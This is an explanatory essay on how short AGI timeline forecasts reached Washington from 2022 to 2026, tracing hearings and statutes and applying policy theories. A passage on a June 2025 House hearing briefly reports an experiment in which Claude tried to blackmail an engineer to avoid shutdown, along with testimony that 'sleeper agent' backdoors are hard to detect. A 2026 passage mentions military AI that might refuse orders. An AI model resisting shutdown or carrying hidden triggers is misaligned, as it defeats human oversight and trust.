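# How Short AGI Timelines Reached Washington: Epistemic Communities, Policy Entrepreneurs and Advocacy Coalitions

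## What a timeline belief is and how to tell that a government holds one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A timeline belief is a belief about when AGI will arrive, and a short timeline puts its arrival within about ten years. For a long time, few people outside the AI laboratories and a small community of researchers expected AGI that soon. Between 2023 and 2025, the idea appeared in US congressional hearings, in advisory reports and finally in a defence statute.

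Over several decades, political scientists have developed competing theories of how ideas get into government, but researchers studying AI policy were slow to use them. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, observed that writers on AI risk had said a lot about which policies governments should adopt but very little about how governments come to adopt them. Testing the theories on this case requires first defining the claim that "Washington came to believe in AGI", which could mean half a dozen different things.

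### Why the definition changes the forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI. The researchers disclose that they used language models to draft most of the text and then checked it. At one end is AI that can do most economically valuable work. A stricter definition is AI that equals the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. "Transformative" AI is defined by its effects, which must change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

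One of the eight comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues take a well-educated adult as the standard and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. Ten abilities each count for a tenth of the score, and a score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail this standard, because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities and theirs are uneven. Yet Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, citing the coding ability of her company's model Claude. Other commentators doubt that anyone will ever build it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) includes both views and acknowledges that there is no agreed definition.

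The effect on forecasts is large. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date by which machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047. For the "full automation of labor" it was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine better than people at every task could presumably do every job, and the RAND researchers attribute the gap partly to the framing of the question. Both medians were earlier than those of a year before, which were 2060 and 2164, and the direction of that change is better evidence than either date.

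A forecast also needs to specify which stage of AGI it refers to, because a system may exist inside a laboratory well before companies deploy it widely, and they may deploy it well before anyone can measure a change in the economy. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, so the lag may be much shorter this time, but a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can still both be right.

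So a complete timeline belief includes a system, a stage, a date and a probability. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within fifteen can accurately be quoted as saying "three years" or "fifteen". Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with the definition they used and the lead time they thought they had.

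Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which sets up a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, mentions AGI several times but never defines it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). An earlier bill with much of the same wording, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), defined it as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". A commentary in Lawfare took AGI to mean AI that could automate most job functions that now need human thought. A news report, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), used IBM's definition, under which AI matches people at any task. A forecaster using a definition that says "most" would be answering a different question from one using a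 definition that says "any".

### Near, dangerous and a race

People who talk about AGI often treat three beliefs as one: that AGI is near, that it is dangerous, and that a rival state (in practice China) must not reach it first. None of these beliefs implies another.

An investor may expect AGI in four years, look forward to it, and not care who builds it. Perry and Uuk argued for work on catastrophic AI risk without relying on a prediction of when AGI would arrive. Someone can also want to beat China without having any view of AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the dominant position in US politics at the start of 2025 as the wish to preserve a general technological lead over China, which even a person who thinks AGI is a fantasy could hold.

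The race belief contains two claims, one about what the rival is doing and one about what one's own side should do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives examples of people who separate them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argue that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote a scenario that predicts a US-Chinese race without endorsing one. The paper itself rejects the premise that a race to AGI is under way.

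Some critics go further. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that many of the story's promoters stand to gain from it through investments and permissive regulation, and that the actual race is mostly between American companies. These arguments about who tells the story and why would not settle what Chinese leaders intend or, even if they are right about the race, when AGI will arrive.

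The beliefs support each other in practice. Someone who thinks AGI is three years off has more reason to worry about accidents and about who is ahead, so it is easy to mistake evidence that a government holds one belief for evidence that it holds another. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race, which expresses a race belief but gives no date. A congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI comes closer to expressing a timeline belief, since a crash programme makes most sense to people who think AGI is within reach, but it is still not a forecast. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that race stories justify aggressive investment even while doubts remain about whether and when AGI will be feasible. If so, short timelines may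 have less influence in Washington than their adherents suppose.

### Four levels of uptake

A government's "belief" is shorthand for the claims its officials make and the assumptions behind its documents, rules and budgets. Scholars have built scales to measure how far research is used. For one of these, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, surveyed Canadian social scientists about whether their findings had reached each of six stages: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. The survey relied on the researchers' own accounts of their influence. For a belief that entered government from many directions at once, it is more practical to use evidence from the government itself, sorted into four levels.

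| Level | What happens | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Someone raises the belief in an official setting | A question at a hearing | Whether anyone in government accepts it |
| Endorsement | An official asserts it in his or her own voice | A speech, interview or signed statement | Whether the official means it, and whether colleagues agree |
| Action | A body does something that makes sense mainly if the date is right | A directive that assumes a date | Whether the next officeholder will keep it |
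| Institutionalisation | A law, office, budget or routine fixes the belief in place | A statutory duty or budget line | How seriously staff carry it out, and for how long |

A single statement can be both a mention and an endorsement. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal called machines as smart as people "here and now" and added that "one to three years has been the latest prediction", as quoted in a TIME opinion piece. He mentioned the one-to-three-year figure as someone else's prediction, but he expressed urgency of his own, which amounts to endorsing the view that AGI is near, though without a stated definition of AGI.

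The levels also don't have to come in order. On the Canadian ladder, each rung builds on the one below. But a legislature can create an office that few of its members have thought about, because the office is one section of a defence bill that they vote on as a whole.

Section 1535 institutionalises preparation for AGI without committing Congress to a view of when AGI will arrive. The law requires the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to chair a committee that meets at least every three months and whose remit explicitly includes AGI. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The law gives no arrival date for AGI. The committee is to study the path of AI "across multiple time horizons", and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027. A legislator who gave AGI a 5% chance this decade could consistently have voted for Section 1535.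 Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they rate its probability as low, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that they treat AGI the same way.

To test whether a measure reflects a belief in short timelines, one can replace the forecast with a much later one and ask whether the measure still makes sense. If an office would be just as sensible with AGI due in 2060, its existence is little evidence of anyone's timeline. The test can help show that a government holds such a belief but cannot rule it out, because inaction does not prove disbelief. The RAND researchers point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may choose differently because their aims, options and tolerance for risk differ.

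### Three invented officials

If a senator asks a laboratory's chief executive whether AGI will really arrive by 2029, the senator has mentioned a timeline but has not shown belief in it. The senator may be alarmed or may think the idea absurd, and a researcher who searches transcripts for keywords will count both cases the same way.

Suppose a deputy director at a federal agency, who has never spoken publicly about AI, signs an instruction that no contract for outside data analysts may run past 2028, giving as her reason that AI systems will be doing the work by then. Although she hasn't publicly endorsed a short timeline, the instruction is quite strong evidence that she holds one, because without that date she would have no reason to issue it. It isn't evidence of whether she thinks AI is dangerous or worries about China.

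An official can endorse a short timeline even though his policy doesn't depend on it. For example, an under secretary might have wanted tighter controls on chip exports since 2019, to hold back the Chinese army, and begin saying in his speeches in 2025 that AGI is three years away. This formally counts as an endorsement in his own voice. But if forecasters moved the date to 2045, he would drop the claim and still support the controls.

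The under secretary is probably not unusual. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reviews studies of how officials use research and distinguishes instrumental use, where a finding feeds directly into a decision, from conceptual use, where it changes how people think about a problem. Tactical and symbolic uses support a position that someone already holds. The review quotes the political scientist William Gormley, who judges that when officials use science at all, they are more likely to be justifying an opinion than changing one. Only a longer record, covering what the under secretary wanted before he saw the forecast and what he does when it changes, would show that he is using it to justify a position he already held.

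His speeches may still matter even if he is insincere. According to the review, an official who argues from evidence makes that evidence harder for opponents to ignore. A colleague who has to answer the claim about AGI may look into it, become convinced and endorse it sincerely.

### What public words can show

Private belief is hard to observe even in principle. The National Research Council review describes access to officials' thinking as unattainable and questions whether officials themselves could say exactly how they used a piece of research. Officials also have reasons to distort what they say. An agency head might give an urgent forecast to get more money, or stay silent for fear of ridicule. According to the piece in TIME, most policymakers in Washington had until then dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a vague metaphor.

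Historians can get around some of this once archives open. Katagiri and Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 and found that material actions shaped decision-makers' perceptions more than diplomatic words did, and that private messages were more precise than public ones. They studied how governments read an adversary, so their findings apply only loosely to beliefs about AGI. Still, the findings suggest that material actions are the best evidence of what a government believes, followed by internal documents and then speeches. Most internal documents from 2023 to 2025 are still closed.

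Speeches and hearings are still good evidence for other things, including much of what is needed to answer a question about timing. They establish the latest date by which an idea had reached a given office. Officials often name the person or company they got it from, and their remarks show whether the forecast came with a fear of accidents or a fear of China.

### Two questions and the theories that might answer them

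No theory of policymaking can by itself explain why short timelines entered government when they did, some years after researchers began to argue for them, or predict how long they will stay, especially if the predicted dates pass. The National Research Council review found nothing "remotely resembling a powerfully predictive, coherent theory" in the field. The theories do, however, lead researchers to look for different things.

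Peter Haas traces policy to epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. Officials turn to such experts when a problem is technical and uncertain, so evidence of their influence would be advice that officials sought and followed.

In John Kingdon's multiple streams framework, problems, proposals and politics develop separately most of the time. Policy changes when someone joins them during a brief policy window, so timing matters as much as the idea.

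Research on policy entrepreneurs focuses on people and organisations that use their time, money or reputation to get a proposal adopted. On this account, the timing of adoption depends on when they started work and whom they could reach.

In Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith's advocacy coalition framework, a coalition is a group of people from different institutions who share core policy beliefs and act on them together over many years. Those beliefs change slowly, so one would expect a coalition to adopt a forecast only to the extent that it supports a position the coalition already holds.

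There are also simpler explanations. Officials may have copied other governments, or they may have tried the new systems and drawn their own conclusions. Companies that stood to gain may also have persuaded them.

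## When short timelines appeared in Washington, 2022 to 2026

Any explanation has to fit the dates, which begin with OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release came with no forecast of AGI. Helen Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023. She later told senators that ChatGPT may have looked like a one-off leap from the outside, but that the people who built it saw it as one step in a process that had been under way for years (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). On her account, researchers already expected the kind of progress that officials were only starting to notice.

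### Warnings before forecasts

The first public appeals after ChatGPT warned about the dangers of AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. It questioned whether people should build minds that might "eventually" outsmart them, without saying when that might happen. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading laboratories, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and also gave no date.

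Between the two statements, on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal and proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI. thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes his warning that the technology could "go quite wrong". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of the industry, told the same hearing that AGI was not close, loosely suggesting fifty years, but he still wanted regulation.

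The subcommittee heard shorter timelines on 25 July 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record shows that five senators attended the hearing, which had three witnesses: Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* was originally planned as a handful of quotations about extinction risk, but it grew because a surprising amount of the hearing dealt with the subject. Bengio testified that he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. Amodei gave a shorter range for a narrower capability, saying that in two to three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon.

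Blumenthal repeated the narrower forecast, telling the witnesses that several of them had put the worst biological dangers about two years off. In the same opening remarks, published by his office as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he insisted that the future was "here and now". So by the middle of 2023 a senator was already passing on a short forecast, but it was about weapons, and a system could help a terrorist long before it could do most people's jobs.

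President Biden responded to the warnings with an executive order on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report their largest training runs to the government and singled out models that might escape human control or help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks. Its many deadlines were for agencies to write reports and guidance. The order didn't mention AGI, and almost nothing in it depended on AGI arriving soon.

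### Where "one to three years" came from

On 17 September 2024 the same subcommittee heard from people who had worked inside the companies, and this time the hearing included a short timeline for AGI itself. Blumenthal's "one to three years" can be traced to Toner's written testimony, which describes AGI as a goal that many people at the leading companies considered achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. Blumenthal spoke before she did but almost certainly had her text, because he gave the same two ranges in the same order (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). However, he left out the word "some", and his opening statement as chairman presented what Toner had reported as the view of a minority of insiders as "the latest prediction" before his committee.

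Toner didn't adopt the figure herself and told the senators she did not know how long there was to prepare. When Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether OpenAI was doing enough on safety, she answered that it depended entirely on how fast its research went. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were correct, but said they might well be wrong.

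William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, came closer to making a forecast. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) uses OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Saunders told the hearing it was "plausible" that someone could build such a system in as little as three years. Part of his evidence came from an international programming competition he had spent years training for as a schoolboy. OpenAI had just announced a model that went from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. He acknowledged that significant gaps remained and gave no probability.

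It is unclear how much of this Blumenthal believed. His remark that AGI was "here and now" deserves less weight because he had used the phrase about AI in general fourteen months earlier. According to the opinion piece in TIME, he also called the time left until AGI "the 64 billion dollar question", which suggests he hadn't settled on an answer.

His colleagues showed less interest. In their first turns, Dick Durbin asked whether the government had the expertise to regulate AI, John Kennedy asked about labels and licences, Amy Klobuchar asked about journalists' pay and election deepfakes, and Alex Padilla asked about a new agreement under which two companies would let the government test their models. Toner recommended transparency rules, outside audits, whistleblower protection and more research on measurement. She presented these as useful whether or not powerful systems arrived soon, so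 a vote for them would not have revealed what a senator thought about AGI.

### Two official documents at the end of 2024

Five weeks after the hearing, on 24 October 2024, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. It pressed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable models faster, and it gave the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, the job of checking such models for dangers before and after release. Both measures concerned systems that companies had built or were about to build, and the memorandum contains no forecast of AGI. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in a speech that day that the government had to prepare for the whole range of places AI might be in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond, but he made no prediction for any of those years.

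The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They also wanted long-term contracts for AI companies and the highest priority rating in defence procurement. They didn't say when they expected AGI or how long the programme would take.

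In September, Durbin had mentioned the Manhattan Project because the government had funded and staffed it and built the bomb itself, and he wondered how officials could regulate a technology that private companies were building instead. In November, the commission endorsed a race to AGI and used the project as a model for winning it. The commission was an advisory body and had no power to carry out its recommendation.

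### What Buchanan and Vance said in 2025

On 4 March 2025, six weeks after the change of administration, the New York Times published Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI. In the part excerpted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Klein gives the time frame of two to three years, and Buchanan doesn't dispute it. Buchanan said one could draw the lines on the graph and see a transformative technology coming "pretty soon". The journalist Timothy Lee, in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, summarises Buchanan's view as being that transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade.

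Buchanan gave this clear endorsement after leaving office, but it may also reflect what he thought while serving. He described his team as laying a foundation for something that would not arrive "during our time in office" and that the next administration would have to deal with. If he remembers correctly, at least one senior adviser had AGI in mind when the administration produced the executive order and the memorandum, though neither document gives a date for its arrival. The public documents would then understate what their drafters believed. But he was speaking in hindsight, and former officials have an obvious reason to describe an assortment of measures as groundwork. Chip export controls, the one policy he called robustly good to adopt early, also make sense to people with very different views about AGI.

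Klein pressed him on why the government had made almost everything voluntary if the most important technology in history was two or three years off. Buchanan replied that officials should understand what they are doing before they act, and that a person can expect the technology soon without having a 14-point plan for 2027. A commenter on the forum LessWrong concluded that the government hadn't understood at all, since anyone who took the companies at their word would nationalise or ban them. That goes too far, because people who agree on a date can still disagree about what would help. Buchanan's answer does make his belief hard to test, though, because a belief that leads to only a few modest measures leaves little evidence that anyone held it.

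Vice President J.D. Vance came across short timelines in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass people at everything by about the end of 2027. The columnist Ross Douthat published an interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), on 15 May 2025. His conversation with Vance in Rome, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), followed six days later. Vance told him that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

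Vance said he had read a forecast, and he expressed worry about falling behind a rival that hadn't paused. He didn't say that the White House accepted the 2027 date, although some people took his remarks that way. In terms of uptake, this counts as a mention, though by an unusually senior official.

Over the same months, the timelines that witnesses gave Congress got shorter. Toner testified again in May 2025, to a House Judiciary subcommittee. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* records her saying that the heads of the leading companies expected AGI within two to five years. Eight months earlier, she had said that many insiders expected it in 10 or 20 years and some in one to three. The comparison is loose, because chief executives are a different group from staff and have a stronger commercial incentive to predict AGI soon. Her definition of AGI had become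 stricter, though, changing from AI roughly as smart as a human to AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields.

As forecasts shortened, Altman's testimony, at least, became less alarmed. In 2023 he had proposed a licensing agency, but in the Senate in May 2025 he called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous". Thezvi guesses that he was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood. Congress heard shorter forecasts and weaker calls for regulation in the same month, so shorter forecasts did not automatically lead to stronger calls for regulation.

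### The House hearing of June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on 25 June 2025. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), contains several dates for when very advanced AI might arrive, nearly all from one witness, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark avoided the term AGI and spoke of "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He said he believed companies could build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027.

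He gave other figures under questioning. He told Darin LaHood that extremely powerful systems would come in the next 18 months or so, and he told Seth Moulton "single-digit years". He told Jill Tokuda that Congress should be ready in three or four years to discuss what the technology was doing to society. These answers are compatible if the system comes first and its effects follow, but a member who remembered only one might have left expecting a wait of 18 months, or of as long as nine years.

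The other witnesses were vaguer. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said nobody knew when AGI would arrive but reported a "San Francisco consensus" that it might be sooner than anyone was ready for. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, thought the course of the competition was difficult, if not impossible, to predict.

No member of the committee gave a date for AGI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and told his colleagues that its rogue machine army was a form of AGI. He accused China of an all-out push to dominate AGI and announced an AGI Safety Act that would require such systems to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. These remarks express a fear of AGI and of China, but he could have introduced the same bill even if he expected AGI in 2055.

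Tokuda treated AGI as a step towards superintelligence, which she called an existential threat. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone even if America kept control of its own. Neal Dunn had read about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off, and asked whether he should worry. Clark told him not to, because the companies do this research openly. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said that developers could build such "sleeper agents" into a system and that they were very hard to find. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. He also asked what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world", but did not suggest when AGI might arrive.

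Nathaniel Moran came closest to expressing a belief about timelines. He said he understood that AI systems would "soon" be able to conduct their own research and development, and he agreed with Beall that this was a critical red line. He was speaking for himself, so this counts as an endorsement. But "soon" has no outer limit, and automated AI research could come well before AGI by most definitions. Moran had opened by arguing that America would win if government got out of its innovators' way, and nothing he said about the red line seems to have changed that position.

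Congress was then debating whether to stop states from regulating AI. Moulton had just argued against doing so when Clark told him how little time was left, and he said he hoped the forecast would inform his colleagues' votes at the end of the week. Only Ro Khanna's exchange with Clark tied the forecast to a deadline for the government. Khanna asked by when the government needed tests for dangerous systems, and Clark said ideally within a year, before powerful AI arrived.

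Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter published that week, found a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". It described the mood at the hearing as more grounded and durable than that of spring 2023, but acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking. The members' questions were better informed than most of those in September 2024. But the passages the newsletter highlighted are about safety, loss of control and China, so they are good evidence that representatives had begun to take AGI seriously as a danger, but weak evidence that they expected it by any particular year.

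### "A few years" beside "decades"

Three months later, on 17 September 2025, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on AI (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, opened it by saying that some experts warned AGI or "the singularity" was just a few years away, while others thought it was decades away, "if it is even possible". She didn't choose between them, but said the future was too important to leave to chance. Shontel Brown, the senior Democrat, talked about jobs, fraud and retraining.

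In her statement, Mace mentioned short and long timelines equally plainly. She made it a few weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5 met a cool reception, and she may only have been reporting the debate as it then stood.

The short forecasts again came from a witness, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He cited measurements by the research organisation METR showing that the length of task AI agents can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. GPT-5 could manage tasks that take a human engineer two hours and 17 minutes, so two more doublings, over eight to 14 months, would bring agents to tasks that take a full working day. He also thought it plausible that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians would appear by the end of 2025. Members could at least check his extrapolation from METR's data, which they could not do with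 earlier testimony about what people inside the companies believed.

For transformative AI, though, Hammond cited Clark's testimony to another House committee, telling the subcommittee that Clark expected it as soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027. A chairman had similarly taken Toner's range from a witness's text and repeated it in a speech. A count of mentions would include Clark's forecast twice, although both mentions reflect one person's estimate.

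### 2026: alarm about systems that exist

On 16 April 2026 another House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a press report on the event, describes a discussion that soon turned to existential risk. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who had also attended Mace's hearing, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members he didn't think AI would kill them, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

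The lawmakers at the roundtable worried mostly about problems that already existed. Several brought up Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic had restricted because of its apparent ability to break into banks and government agencies. Others raised federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, sexual deepfakes, the use of AI in the war with Iran, and military systems that might refuse lethal orders on "moral" grounds. Dave Min, a California Democrat, expected his constituents to feel the effects "very soon" and feared a revolution. Maxwell Frost of Florida imagined a house on fire in ten years if Congress failed to set rules, but he was describing how long neglect would take to do its damage, not when AGI would arrive. The lawmakers showed considerable concern about present systems without expressing a belief about AGI timelines.

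In September, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work behind modern AI, privately briefed members of Congress and urged them to act early, NDTV Profit (September 2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act Before AI Becomes Harder...*. That advice holds for anyone who thinks AI will be harder to govern later, whether that means 2028 or 2045. The briefing is evidence of what members heard but doesn't establish what they concluded.

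President Trump and the heads of six technology companies then signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. One could ask for these measures from any company with a risky product today, and the accord would need almost no change if superintelligence were expected much later. Its title, however, would suggest that the signatories expect superintelligence before long, since the term normally means AI far beyond human ability.

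On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026). This name is harder to dismiss as a sign of short timelines, because few presidents would give an intelligence chief such a force for something they expected in 2060. But Trump may be using "super intelligence" as a grand name for today's AI industry. If so, the force reflects concern about present systems, or pride in them. Creating it was a policy action, and perhaps the start of an institution, but it came with no forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Voters elect a new Congress on 3 November 2026, and it is not yet clear how the winners will talk about AGI.

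### The order of events

| When | Who, and to whom | Date or range for AGI or similar | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar–May 2023 | Open letter and extinction statement, to the public | None | None yet |
| May 2023 | Marcus, to the Senate | Perhaps 50 years | Mention |
| Jul 2023 | Bengio, to the Senate | A few years or decades | Mention |
| Oct 2023 | Biden's executive order | None | Action on risk |
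| Sep 2024 | Toner and Saunders, to the Senate | 1–3 or 10–20 years; "as little as three" | Mention |
| Sep 2024 | Blumenthal, to the same hearing | Repeats Toner's ranges | Endorses "near", not the figure |
| Oct 2024 | National Security Memorandum | None | Action on current and coming models |
| Nov 2024 | US-China commission, to Congress | None | Endorses a race to AGI |
| Mar 2025 | Buchanan, to the New York Times | Before 2030 | Endorsement, after leaving office |
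| May 2025 | Vance, to the New York Times | None of his own | Mention |
| Jun 2025 | Clark, to the House | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Mention |
| Jun 2025 | Moran, at the same hearing | "Soon", for automated AI research | Endorsement, undated |
| Sep 2025 | Mace, opening a House hearing | "A few years" or "decades" | Mention of both |
| Apr 2026 | House roundtable | None | Concern about present systems |
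| Sep 2026 | Hinton, to members of Congress | Urged early action | Concern |
| Sep–Oct 2026 | Accord and Super Intelligence Force | None | Action, timeline unclear |

Concern about risk came before short AGI timelines. Among witnesses, the gap was about two months, counting from Altman's testimony to Bengio's. Among elected officials, it was well over a year, since Blumenthal was worried in May 2023 but did not repeat a short date for AGI until September 2024. Biden signed his executive order between those dates. A theory in which officials first accept a forecast and then become alarmed therefore has the order backwards.

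Almost every date in the table comes from a witness, a company or a former official. Sitting members of Congress repeated such dates or said "soon". The measures that governments adopted contain no such dates, including the one Congress passed at the end of 2025 to create a Pentagon steering committee. Talk of dates peaked between September 2024 and September 2025. By October 2026, shortly before the start of Clark's window, "superintelligence" was in the title of a White House accord, and the discussion in Congress had moved to what the models could already do.

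## Epistemic communities: influence through recognised expertise

Nearly every predicted date for AGI that reached Congress came from someone who could claim to know more about AI than the members listening. Peter Haas developed his theory for situations like this. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. These professionals may come from several disciplines and needn't be natural scientists.

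Besides expertise, members of an epistemic community must share values, which give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces a problem and what a given policy would do about it. They also agree on tests of validity, the standards by which they accept or reject claims in their field. Finally, they have a common policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at the problem in the belief that this will make people better off. One of Haas's cases is the scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer. Their central causal belief was that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, and their policy enterprise was to restrict these chemicals.

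Haas uses a pair of diagrams to separate epistemic communities from other groups that try to influence policy. Combined, they look like this:

| Group | Causal beliefs | Values | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Interest group or social movement | Not shared | Shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Discipline or profession | Shared | Not shared | Agreed | Not shared |
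| Coalition of agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Legislators and single agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

Cetologists, whaling company managers and environmental lobbyists all took part in the international debate over whaling. According to Haas, only the cetologists would have had to leave it if new evidence had undermined their beliefs about whales.

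Researchers seldom apply the definition this strictly. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cite Haas's essay, but very few that check a group against the four features. Most use the term for any experts who give policy advice, and AGI forecasters qualify by that standard.

### From uncertainty to office

Haas describes influence as developing through uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Officials face a problem they don't understand well enough to tell which policy would work, or even where their own interests lie. They turn to specialists, who explain how the parts of the problem connect, who would win or lose, and what would follow from acting or waiting. The influence lasts if members of the community take posts in ministries, regulators and advisory bodies, where they can build their views into these bodies' routine work.

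This process often starts only after a shock, because officials don't always notice the limits of their own understanding. A crisis can make standard procedures useless and leave leaders unsure who their allies are, so for a time they can't rely on habit or judgments of political advantage to decide what to do. Specialists can also cause the shock by publishing a finding that alarms both the public and officials.

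Haas's account allows for officials who use experts cynically. Some of the scholars he worked with expected leaders to defer to anyone who could give credible technical advice, while others expected them to defer only to advice that served their existing goals. Haas adds that when officials call in experts for political cover, the experts sometimes succeed in imposing their own views.

Haas writes that officials need an account of a process and of how different actions would affect it, rather than guesses about "the probability of discrete events". This makes his essay awkward to apply to timelines, because "AGI by 2027" is a guess about a discrete event. He allows that officials may want probabilities to judge how grave a situation is, but points out that they can also use them to justify waiting until someone else is responsible.

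The objection is only partly right, because the best-known forecasts also describe a process. In *AI 2027*, the date follows from a story about how companies use AI to speed up AI research. An official who takes in that mechanism, rather than remembering only the year, has received the kind of knowledge Haas means. Most of the officials who mentioned short timelines in public gave a year or a range and said little about the mechanism. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who spoke of AI systems conducting their own research but gave no year, was an exception.

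### The arms control precedent

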